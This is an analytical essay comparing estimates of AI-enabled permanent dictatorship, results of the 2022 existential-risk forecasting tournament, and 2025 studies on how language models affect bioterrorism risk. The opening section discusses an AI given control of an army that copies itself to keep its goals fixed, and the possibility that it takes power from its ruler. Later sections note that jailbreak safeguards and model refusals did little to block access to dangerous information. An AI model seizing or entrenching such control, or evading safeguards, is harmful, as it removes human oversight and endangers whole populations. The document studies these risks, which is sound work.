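Caplan wrote before people had to take powerful AI seriously as a tool of government. The current version of Clare's longer 2024 profile for 80,000 Hours, *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, gives AI the central role. Like Stead and Hobbs, it argues that AI could remove the usual causes of a dictatorship's fall. A state with much better AI than its rivals might be able to subdue them with threats alone, and could then watch for anyone else developing dangerous technology.

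The most important claim is that a dictator could solve the problem of succession by having an AI system enforce his values after his death. He could give it control of the army, the police cameras and the state's cyber weapons. To keep its goals constant, he could have it make many copies of itself, use error-correcting software to detect and repair any alteration, and move to new hardware as the old machines wore out. Caplan did not consider this solution and looked instead to brain scans, genetic screening and longer lives for rulers. A regime could also survive next to richer and freer countries if their example did not weaken the system's enforcement of its rules.

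80,000 Hours refers readers to *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, on whether a ruler could entrench long-term control with AI. It calls the report the most extensive discussion of this question it has seen, but doesn't cite any probability from it. The only outside estimate it quotes is Caplan's.

Even if the method is feasible, a dictator might not be able to use it. Error correction keeps an AI's goals from changing, but it can't make them suitable for situations the dictator never imagined. He would also have to be sure that the system shared his goals before he gave it control of the army. If he was wrong, he would lose power to it, and the result would be closer to Ord's "unaligned AI" than to a human dictatorship. 80,000 Hours adds that new technology could also help opponents, for example by letting them share information.

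### From 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 330

In August 2024, Clare introduced the longer profile to newsletter readers in 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* and put the chance of stable totalitarianism at "much less than 1%". The first version of the profile supported this figure with a chain estimate. When 80,000 Hours posted the profile on the Effective Altruism Forum that October, it said it had already updated it in response to feedback but didn't say what had changed. The current version uses a different chain.

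| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Someone invents an AI system that gives its controller a decisive edge over rivals: 10% | Future technologies, particularly AI, make entrenchment technically possible: 25% |
| Step 2 | A totalitarian state invents it first, or the first state to invent it becomes totalitarian: 3% | A leader or group tries to use the technology to entrench its rule: 25% |
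| Step 3 | The state manages to use AI to entrench its rule perpetually: 1% | The leader or group gains a decisive advantage over rivals and succeeds: 5% |
| Period | "At some point" | Roughly the next century |
| Result | 0.003%, or 1 in 30,000 | 0.3%, or 1 in 330 |

The products are

10% × 3% × 1% = 0.003%

25% × 25% × 5% = 0.3125%

so the estimate rose about a hundredfold. The higher number is also for a shorter period, since the first chain had no end date. The figure 0.3% appears in both versions with different meanings. In the first, Clare multiplied 10% by 3% and got a 0.3% chance that a totalitarian regime gains unprecedented power, whether or not it keeps it. In the revised version, 0.3% is the chance that a regime succeeds in entrenching itself.

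The increase can't be divided neatly among the steps because the steps have changed. Gaining a decisive edge over rivals was the first step and is now part of the last. The first step is now only whether permanent rule becomes technically possible, which used to be part of the final step's 1%. The old second step, about which state invents the technology first, is gone.

Dropping that condition was an improvement, because a dictator who doesn't invent the technology may still be able to buy, copy or steal it later. 80,000 Hours describes this possibility under the heading "One country is lost", where a totalitarian government in a large country uses AI and surveillance to rule its own people indefinitely. The old chain also didn't clearly cover a company that invented the system and then used it to take over a state.

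The new chain still doesn't clearly cover a dictatorship confined to one country. Its last step seems to require a decisive advantage over rivals, but a ruler who only wants to control his own population may not need one over other countries. 80,000 Hours says that the capture of one very powerful country may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. If "rivals" means other countries, the chain leaves out much of this risk. If it means rivals at home, the 0.3% covers more than world dictatorship and is harder to compare with Caplan's number.

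The second step also looks low. 80,000 Hours reports that about half the world's countries are autocracies. Several Chinese emperors took elixirs of immortality, Kim Il-Sung received blood transfusions from young Koreans, and Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions of state dollars on life-extension research. If technology made permanent rule possible, a 75% chance that nobody would try it within a century is hard to believe. Raising this step to 100% and leaving the others unchanged gives 1.25%, or 1 in 80.

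The remaining 5% is a guess about an attempt that nobody has yet been able to make. 80,000 Hours says the true value could be much higher or lower, and that its estimate is low partly because people would try hard to prevent such an awful outcome. Someone who doubted that other countries would resist, and doubled the 5%, would double the result.

The chain also doesn't cover every way a world dictatorship could arise. In Caplan's scenario, countries merge peacefully and their common government later turns tyrannical. The profile mentions this route, but it fits the three steps badly because the new regime might have no rivals left to beat. Clare's 0.3% and Caplan's 5% therefore come mostly from different scenarios. Part of the gap also comes from their time spans, since Caplan allows a thousand years for the regime to emerge and Clare allows about a hundred.

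### Control of part of the future

David Althaus, who wrote an article with Tobias Baumann on long-term risks from malevolent rulers, objected to the estimate of 1 in 30,000. He agreed with Clare that a totalitarian regime is very unlikely to control all or even most of humanity's future. But he thought it considerably more likely, "perhaps even more than 1%", that a totalitarian or fanatical regime would control a substantial part of it and cause enormous suffering indefinitely. He added that he hadn't thought much about the probability.

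Althaus mainly disagreed with Clare's claim that most other countries have a strong incentive to resist a totalitarian superpower. He replied that autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the Second World War, and that Russia, China, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela seem to have formed a loose alliance today. He guessed that autocracies account for 20–25% of the world economy, so a naive extrapolation would give them a similar share of the future, provided they didn't reform. He added that free countries might decide that removing them wasn't worth a war.

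The argument depends mostly on that proviso. A share of today's economy is a reasonable first guess at a share of future power, but it doesn't show whether the regimes will last, which is what Caplan and Clare were trying to estimate. Caplan's history gives a reason to expect totalitarian states to soften while free countries exist beside them. It gives much less reason to expect this of authoritarian states, which can let their people see the outside world without losing their loyalty, and most of today's autocracies are authoritarian. But a durable authoritarian bloc may cause much less suffering than a totalitarian one. Althaus allows that most people in China, apart from political prisoners and the Uyghurs, are probably doing fairly well.

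The alliance is also weak. Its members share no ideology, and some, such as Iran's clerics and China's communists, ought to be enemies. The victors of the Second World War split into hostile blocs soon after winning. Althaus accepts that the alliance is loose but thinks shared hatred of Western democracy may hold it together.

He is more worried about fanatics, who might use AI to protect their beliefs from later correction. In a small pilot survey he ran, 22% of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish sinners. These answers are weak evidence about what a regime would do, but they suggest that a ruler with such aims would find some supporters.

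Clare's revised profile goes some way towards Althaus's view by treating permanent rule over one large country as a serious possibility, but it keeps the sentence about other countries' incentives that Althaus disputed. The gap between Althaus's 1% and Clare's 1 in 30,000 doesn't measure how far they disagree, because the two numbers estimate different events. Althaus gave no number for control of the whole world, and Clare gave none for control of part of it.

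## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Caplan, Clare and Althaus each defined their own event, so their estimates can differ even where they agree about the world. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasting, asked 169 people the same questions about global disasters and paid them to argue about the answers. The median superforecaster gave a 0.01% chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median biorisk expert gave 1%. The organisers did not ask for the chance of a permanent dictatorship.

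### Who took part and what they did

Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, planned the tournament in 2021 with Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research had identified the superforecasters. At the time, Ord's table was new and Covid-19 had people thinking about pandemics. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger says they could find only scattered estimates like Ord's and one conference survey whose participants had answered very quickly. He and his colleagues then spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction.

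The tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, by Williams and the institute, lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar's write-up of the AI results, also with the institute, lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. That must be a slip, since her own table records answers from 88 superforecasters.

Participants first made forecasts alone. The organisers then put superforecasters on teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, to discuss the questions and revise their answers. Next they merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and everyone debated and revised again. Finally, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could update its own. Participants wrote down their reasons at every stage, and each team kept a shared page with the strongest arguments for its median forecast and for plausible higher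 and lower ones. Everyone had to answer the main questions about risk, for dates up to 2100, plus a random selection of shorter-run questions.

According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers promised to pay prizes for accurate forecasts on questions about 2024 and 2030 once those years had passed. They also paid for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

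### Scoring a forecast for 2100

For a question about 2024, organisers can wait for the answer and apply a proper scoring rule, one under which people do best by reporting the probability they really believe. A common example is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives probability p to an event, the score is (1 − p)² if it happens and p² if it doesn't, and lower is better. Someone who believes the true chance is q expects a score of

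q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is smallest when p = q. Exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse.

A prize awarded in 2100 would not motivate forecasters, and nobody could award it if humanity were extinct. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback is slow and good early indicators are hard to find. The organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted the forecasts of the other superforecasters and the experts, and those whose predictions were closest scored best.

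Reciprocal scoring rests on the idea that if the other forecasters are careful, the best way to guess their answers is to think carefully about the question oneself. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) found some evidence for this. They randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal scoring, to an ordinary proper scoring rule, or to a control group with neither. The first two groups were equally accurate, and both beat the control group. But the experiment needed questions whose answers could be checked, so no one can repeat it for forecasts about 2100.

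A weakness of the method is that it rewards people for predicting a shared mistake and doesn't directly reward their own forecasts. Someone who privately believes the risk is 5% can score well by predicting that everyone else will say 0.1%, without changing their own estimate.

In the tournament, people with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. Hadshar reports that the five AI specialists in the top fifth of experts gave a median of 0.24% for extinction from AI by 2100, against 3% for AI specialists as a whole. Superforecasters scored better than experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups predicted experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community who have discussed forecasts together for years, so their advantage may come from knowing each other's habits.

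### The pandemic figures

The organisers asked about pandemics that cause catastrophe or extinction in a survey separate from the main tournament, once before it and once after, and did not ask for reasons. They worried about information hazards, specifically that written explanations of how a pathogen could kill billions might give an attacker ideas. In the main tournament, participants debated a smaller disaster, a pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years.

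| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters (median) | Biorisk experts (median) | How the organisers asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity in five years | 4% | 10.25% | Main tournament |
| Unmodified pathogen does the same | 3.63% | 8.14% | Main tournament |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% in five years | 0.8% | 3% | Separate survey |
| Unmodified pathogen does the same | 1% | 0.85% | Separate survey |
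| Engineered pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% | Separate survey |
| Unmodified pathogen causes extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% | Separate survey |

Williams also calls the unmodified pathogens "natural", though an unmodified virus can still escape from a laboratory.

In the tournament, "extinction" meant a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, even if the survivors' descendants eventually rebuilt civilisation. A permanent collapse with a million survivors would not count, but Ord's 1 in 30 includes such outcomes. The experts' 1% is about a third of Ord's figure. The superforecasters' 0.01% is more than 300 times smaller than Ord's figure and 50 times larger than Fodor's.

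For engineered pathogens, the gap between the two groups' estimates widens with the severity of the disaster. The experts' estimate is about 2.6 times the superforecasters' for 1% of humanity dead, nearly four times for 10% dead, and 100 times for extinction. Judging very roughly from the medians, the experts seem to have thought that about one in three engineered catastrophes would end in extinction, while the superforecasters thought about 1 in 80 would. The experts' fraction is hard to defend, because a catastrophe in the tournament could leave 90% of humanity alive, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed only a 1 in 10 chance of extinction even after five billion deaths.

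The expert figure also comes from very few people. Fourteen biorisk experts answered the first survey and seven answered the second, compared with 89 and 73 superforecasters. If all seven answered the extinction question, the median of 1% is the fourth-highest reply. Of the original fourteen, eight were graduate students, one was a professor, and only one worked in synthetic biology.

They were probably also more worried than most of their profession. The organisers recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk and through the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and takes such risks seriously. About 42% of all the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage of the full report that readers discussed in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing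 “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One of those readers noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that people willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers are unusually open to strange ideas. Williams agrees that the group isn't representative of biosecurity experts.

Participants' answers about particular dangers do not fit well with their overall estimates. The experts gave a higher chance than the superforecasters of an engineered pandemic killing 800 million people, but they forecast fewer bioweapon attacks that kill at least 100,000. For those attacks, the experts' medians were zero for both states and non-state groups, while the superforecasters' medians added up to about 0.19. The experts also forecast slightly fewer laboratory escapes that kill over 1,000 people, at 0.5 against 0.68. They forecast more bioweapon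 attacks that kill at least 1,000 people before 2050, with medians adding up to 3.4 against the superforecasters' 2.

Williams suggests that people may not have connected their overall estimates to the individual routes, or that the experts may have had another route in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen by itself. The estimates also cover different periods, and someone could expect very little risk before 2050 and much more in the following fifty years. The experts who answered the final survey may also not be the ones who answered each optional question, which matters because there were so few of them. Williams's first explanation would undermine both groups' estimates, because anyone who wants to check a 1% or a 0.01% estimate has to start from the routes.

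Every group in the tournament thought biological risk less likely than AI or nuclear war to cause extinction. The superforecasters put extinction from nuclear war at 0.074%, about seven times their figure for engineered pathogens. Ord, by contrast, considers engineered pandemics 33 times as likely as nuclear war to destroy humanity's future.

### The case for high and low pandemic estimates

Because the organisers merged the teams, the shared pages record the arguments for high and low forecasts but not which group made them. The pages cover the questions that participants were allowed to discuss, so they explain the 4% and 10.25% forecasts better than the 0.01% and 1% forecasts.

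For unmodified pathogens, teams began with history. Most thought that diseases had killed over 1% of humanity in a five-year period at a rate of about 0.3% to 0.35% a year. Over the 78 years to 2100, that gives

1 − (1 − 0.003)^78 ≈ 21%

1 − (1 − 0.0035)^78 ≈ 24%

Both groups ended far below this, at 3.63% and 8.14%. They pointed to vaccines, antibiotics, disease surveillance and better general health. One team added that many of the worst epidemics struck when an old disease reached people who had never been exposed to it, as smallpox did in the Americas, and that few such populations remain in a connected world. Participants cited faster travel, ageing populations, climate change and new contact between people and animals as reasons for higher estimates. Many teams listed these points without weighing them against each other.

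Teams had much less history to use for engineered pathogens. Most counted only attacks that had killed enough people to meet the question's threshold, which gave them a starting rate of zero on most of the bioweapons questions. The main exception was Japan's use of biological weapons against China in the Second World War.

Those who gave higher estimates argued that technology will let more people make or modify dangerous pathogens, and several thought attack would remain easier than defence. A weapon that kills indiscriminately might appeal to a state that wants a deterrent but has no nuclear weapons, or to a group that wants to kill everyone. Future attackers might also be able to protect their own population in advance, or aim a disease at people with particular genes.

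The sceptics doubted that anyone could easily make a virus both lethal and contagious enough. They also doubted that anyone would want to use one, because a pathogen is hard to aim, costly to develop and unproven in war. One participant asked why a state would choose it when "bullets, poisons, nukes" are easier to aim at an enemy. This argument is good for most governments but weaker for an accidental release or a group like Aum Shinrikyo, which are the cases that matter most for an estimate like 1%.

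### Why few people changed their minds

The groups' estimates of catastrophe stayed within the same order of magnitude before and after the tournament. But their estimates of extinction from engineered pathogens moved apart, as the superforecasters' median fell by about a factor of ten while the experts' rose slightly. Dropout didn't cause this, since Williams found the same pattern among people who answered both surveys.

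Participants blamed the format for some of the failure. In comments on the announcement, one said he had never changed his mind in a slow exchange of written comments and had wanted to set up calls. Another said he worked alongside a dozen people with mostly anonymous usernames and waited more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten the details. He also said a single pandemic forecast took him about 90 minutes.

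Better discussion might not have narrowed the disagreement much. The institute later brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI, one side putting the chance of AI catastrophe at about 25% and the other at 0.1%. Each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. They still barely converged, although Karger thinks they understood each other's arguments by the end. Learning the answer to the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 could be expected to close only about one point of the 25-point gap.

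Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they are unlikely to face an embarrassing result soon. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried other people were. The explanation can apply equally to sceptics, who will not face an embarrassing result before 2100 either.

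Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. Karger takes this as a sign that participants had different general beliefs about how fragile the world is. But the experts were not more pessimistic about every risk. Both groups put extinction from non-human causes such as asteroids, which have a long physical record, at about 0.004%, and their estimates for an unmodified pathogen killing 10% of humanity were also close. Their estimates differed widely for risks without a usable record, where participants had to rely more on general beliefs.

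### Democracy, but not dictatorship

The risk questions covered AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens, non-human causes and the total from all causes. None covered dictatorship or lock-in. As in the 2008 survey, the organisers defined their outcomes by deaths, so a permanent dictatorship would not count towards the total, even if AI had made it possible. The experts' totals were 6% for extinction by 2100 and 20% for a catastrophe, and the superforecasters' were 1% and 9%.

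Karger says they asked about the long-run future of democracy. The answers might help forecast democratic backsliding, but they can't give a probability of unrecoverable dystopia, because a world with fewer democracies in some future year may have more later.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

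| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

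*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar result from an earlier contest, which Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated AI benchmark results by the widest margin and continued to do so in the second year, after machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved.

The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also less accurate on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only on AI.

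The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public, but the average participant did not beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or another that extended the current trend. The median of everybody's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not beat the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen.

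The institute then compared each person's accuracy with their estimates for 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Karger had told Rodriguez in 2024 that he expected a muddy result, because benchmark scores and the price of a training run depend on different things from humanity's survival over 80 years.

So the check gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.01% to the experts' 1%, or the reverse, although the superforecasters are known for their accuracy. Scores on short-run questions barely differ between two small probabilities. If an event doesn't happen, a 1% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0001 and a 0.01% forecast gets a score even closer to zero. By contrast, if the AI result on MATH is treated as a yes-or-no event, the superforecasters' 9.3% would score 0.82 and the experts' 21.4% would score 0.62, a gap about 2,000 times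 larger. Even in 2100 the evidence will be weak, since the experts' figure implies a 99% chance that no engineered pathogen will have caused extinction by then, and the superforecasters' figure implies a 99.99% chance.

The errors about AI also affect how to read the pandemic figures. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Those who thought AI would help people make pathogens, but expected it to improve slowly, should have given a higher pandemic estimate if they had foreseen its actual pace. How much higher depends on whether AI also helps defenders, and the pandemic survey did not include estimates under different assumptions about AI. Experts did give such estimates in a 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. Superforecasters were more wrong about AI than experts were, but this is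 a weak reason to correct their pandemic figure by more than the biorisk experts'. The institute compared superforecasters with experts answering in their own fields, so the better AI forecasts came from AI specialists and tell us little about the seven people behind the 1% estimate.

The next large set of questions will resolve in 2030. Both groups expected that by then the World Health Organization would have declared about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each.

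## Two estimates of how language models change pandemic risk

Unlike the 2022 tournament, two projects published in 2025 estimated how pandemic risk would change if large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, became better at biology. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts, and Luca Righetti, then a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, built a chain estimate for attacks by lone individuals. In both estimates, certain improvements in AI multiply the yearly risk by roughly five to seven. Righetti co-wrote the Forecasting Research Institute's study, and the institute helped him run a survey for his own, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the projects were independent.

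### What the experts forecast

Bridget Williams, Righetti and eleven colleagues surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in July 2025. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to a TIME report that WISH Pittsburgh reposted. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. Among them, 78% had a doctorate and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work. They were a much stronger group than the tournament's biorisk experts, most of whom were graduate students.

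The median expert estimated a 0.3% probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts then gave new probabilities for thirteen scenarios in which language models had reached some stated level of ability by early 2026. The median rose to 1.5% for the scenario in which a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment. Some other abilities raised it by a similar amount. The institute's summary describes the generalists' results as similar but gives no figures for them.

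The event is far milder than the ones in the tournament. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would have to kill about 800 times as many to reach 1% of humanity, and Covid-19 would easily have counted if people had caused it. The study provides no estimate for extinction. Its near date, 2028, is an advantage, but one year's outcome will be weak evidence about so small a probability.

The median also doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. The institute's chart has a 95% confidence interval around each median, but that indicates how much the median might move with another sample of similar experts, not how far apart the experts were. A later survey by the institute, reported by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, gives a better idea of the spread. It put nearly the same question to 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity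 experts and 17 virologists. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

Some critics doubt that the 46 experts represent their field. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that only 3% of the roughly 1,500 invited experts finished the survey. The researchers had told them that it would take 5 to 15 hours. People who think the subject is overblown have little reason to spend that long on it, which would push the median up. But the long survey also means that respondents had thought about the question, whereas the replies at the 2008 conference were quick. The post puts more weight on a 2026 survey by Sabra and colleagues, in which 13 of 25 invited biosecurity experts took part. They were seriously concerned about engineered pathogens and slightly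 more concerned about natural ones. That survey is also small, and levels of concern can't replace probability estimates.

### A milestone that arrived years early

Most respondents expected language models to match the top virology team only after 2030. In April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that had helped create the test, found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched it. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while o3 scored 43.8%. The model outscored 94% of the virologists on the same questions. The institute thought that models had probably also reached another of the thirteen levels, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

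The experts' 0.3% therefore rested partly on a mistaken belief about AI. Let E be the epidemic and C the condition that a model matches the top team by early 2026. A consistent forecaster's overall probability is

P(E) = P(E | C) × P(C) + P(E | not C) × (1 − P(C))

Suppose an expert gave 1.5% for the epidemic if C held, and thought C had a 5% chance of holding (an invented figure). An overall estimate of 0.3% then implies about 0.24% for the epidemic if C did not hold:

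1.5% × 5% + 0.24% × 95% ≈ 0.3%

About three-quarters of this expert's 0.3% estimate came from the scenario in which models had not yet passed the test. Once o3 passed it, that scenario was ruled out, and the expert should have raised the estimate to 1.5%.

That step is valid only if the expert has learned nothing else. Someone who expects a model to pass the test in the 2030s will probably picture a world where AI has also advanced in many other ways, and the 1.5% includes the danger from those advances. If a model passes in 2025, those advances may not have happened yet. The expert then needs a probability given C and everything else about the actual situation, which the researchers didn't ask for.

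The experts' other answers also suggest that they put too much weight on the test. When the researchers asked them to assume that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus, the median was 1.25%, lower than the median for the test score. The score probably should not be more alarming than this, because it matters mainly as evidence that models could help people do such things. The two medians may come from different experts, and the gap is small compared with the disagreement among forecasters, but it is still a reason not to rely on the exact size of the fivefold increase.

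Parry and colleagues ran their first survey after August 2025, at least four months after o3's result, and their median was still 0.3%, not 1.5%. The event they asked about was slightly broader, since it also included outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. Their respondents were different, and some may not have heard about o3's result, so the survey doesn't prove that the earlier experts would have stayed at 0.3%. The 1.5% may be best understood as the early 2025 experts' prediction of how worried they would be after such a result.

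### What the safeguards assumed

The researchers also asked the experts to assume that AI had enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus, and that governments and companies had responded with two protective measures. One was a requirement in major economies that companies selling synthetic DNA and RNA screen their customers and orders, and the other concerned the AI models. With both measures in place, the median estimate for the 50% case fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, which removes about nine-tenths of the increase over the 0.3% baseline.

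The 0.4% estimate depends on closing the models' weights. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, describes the measure for models as a requirement that frontier models be proprietary, combined with safeguards against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into answering requests it should refuse. The institute's list of key findings mentions only the jailbreaking safeguards, and the study's abstract refers simply to "LLM safeguards".

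The 0.4% estimate also doesn't isolate the effect of closing the weights, because it assumes safeguards against jailbreaking and DNA screening as well. Screening might account for most of the fall. It works the same way whichever model a customer has used, whereas safeguards against jailbreaking do little once users can retrain a model.

### The trial of novices in a laboratory

The experts had guessed how much a model helps an untrained person. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured this for the models of summer 2025 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The nonprofit Active Site ran the trial, and Righetti was one of the paper's senior authors. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic,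 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) turned off.

Each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Their only training was in safety and, before random assignment, in how to use language models. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks.

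Five of the 76 people without models succeeded (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with models (5.2%). The difference is not statistically significant (P = 0.759), but with only nine successes in total, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from models cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters to models more than doubling it.

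Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with models did better in four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without models (P = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models was ahead on 21 of them. They also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main analysis, which they had specified in advance.

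The participants' records suggest why the models helped so little. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often recommended the wrong materials for the cloning task, an error novices can't easily spot. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and people who had models thought less of them by the end than in the second week.

Novices do much better with models when the work is on a screen. Scale AI gave non-experts ten biology tasks from eight sets of test questions, and those who could use several leading models consistently outperformed those limited to internet search. It also found that the models' refusals did little to keep participants from the relevant information. So novices seem to have trouble turning good advice into lab work, which tests like the Virology Capabilities Test don't measure.

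The trial does not prove that models add nothing to the risk. Its participants had almost no training, and a trained biologist who could spot a bad answer might gain more. The models have also improved since mid-2025. On the other hand, a real attacker would not have a free, fully stocked laboratory, and the trial left out every step after making a virus.

### How forecasters reacted to the trial

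Parry and colleagues had asked their 77 forecasters to predict the result before seeing it. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the group with models to finish the core tasks. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%. Virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant, but their order was the same in over 75% of the samples the researchers simulated to check it.

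The forecasting errors went in opposite directions. Experts in early 2025 thought models would take at least five more years to match a top team on the written test, but models did so almost immediately. Forecasters later that year thought models would more than double a novice's success in the laboratory, but the models had no clear effect. Both errors make it less clear how much a high test score raises the risk of an epidemic, which the 1.5% was meant to estimate.

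Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, after learning the trial's result. Their median for the 2028 outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, thirty did not change them and nine raised them. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the figure fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The estimates also became much closer together. That may reflect the new evidence, but the forecasters had also seen one another's estimates, and people often move towards the group without having better reasons.

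The researchers then asked the forecasters how their estimates would change if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of the people with models succeeded and only 5% of the others did, their median estimate would rise to 0.7%. If half of the people with models succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%, close to the 1.25% from the earlier study's scenario in which half of non-experts could make influenza virus. The two results support each other to some extent, since different people answered questions about broadly similar abilities. But the forecasters' median prediction was that only 7% of the people with models would succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. If they are underestimating AI, as forecasters did with the written test, their current estimate of 0.2% is too low.

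| Assumption | Median yearly probability of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| **46 experts, early 2025** | |
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| Models match the top virology team | 1.5% |
| Models enable half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with closed weights, jailbreaking safeguards and screening | 0.4% |
| **Parry and colleagues' forecasters, from late 2025** | |
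| Before the trial result | 0.3% |
| After the trial result | 0.2% |
| A later trial finds 25% success with models, 5% without | 0.7% |
| A later trial finds 50% success with models | 1.3% |

### Righetti's chain for lone attackers

The surveys report forecasters' conclusions but little of their reasoning. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, lists the steps behind his estimate. It covers individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic, and excludes states, larger organisations, accidents and diseases such as anthrax.

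His model has six factors: the number of people of a given type, the share of them who could make such a virus, the share of those whom the authorities or other defences would not stop, the share of those left who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack would grow into an epidemic, and the number of people the epidemic would kill. Multiplying the first five gives the yearly probability of an epidemic, and multiplying that by the sixth gives expected deaths per year.

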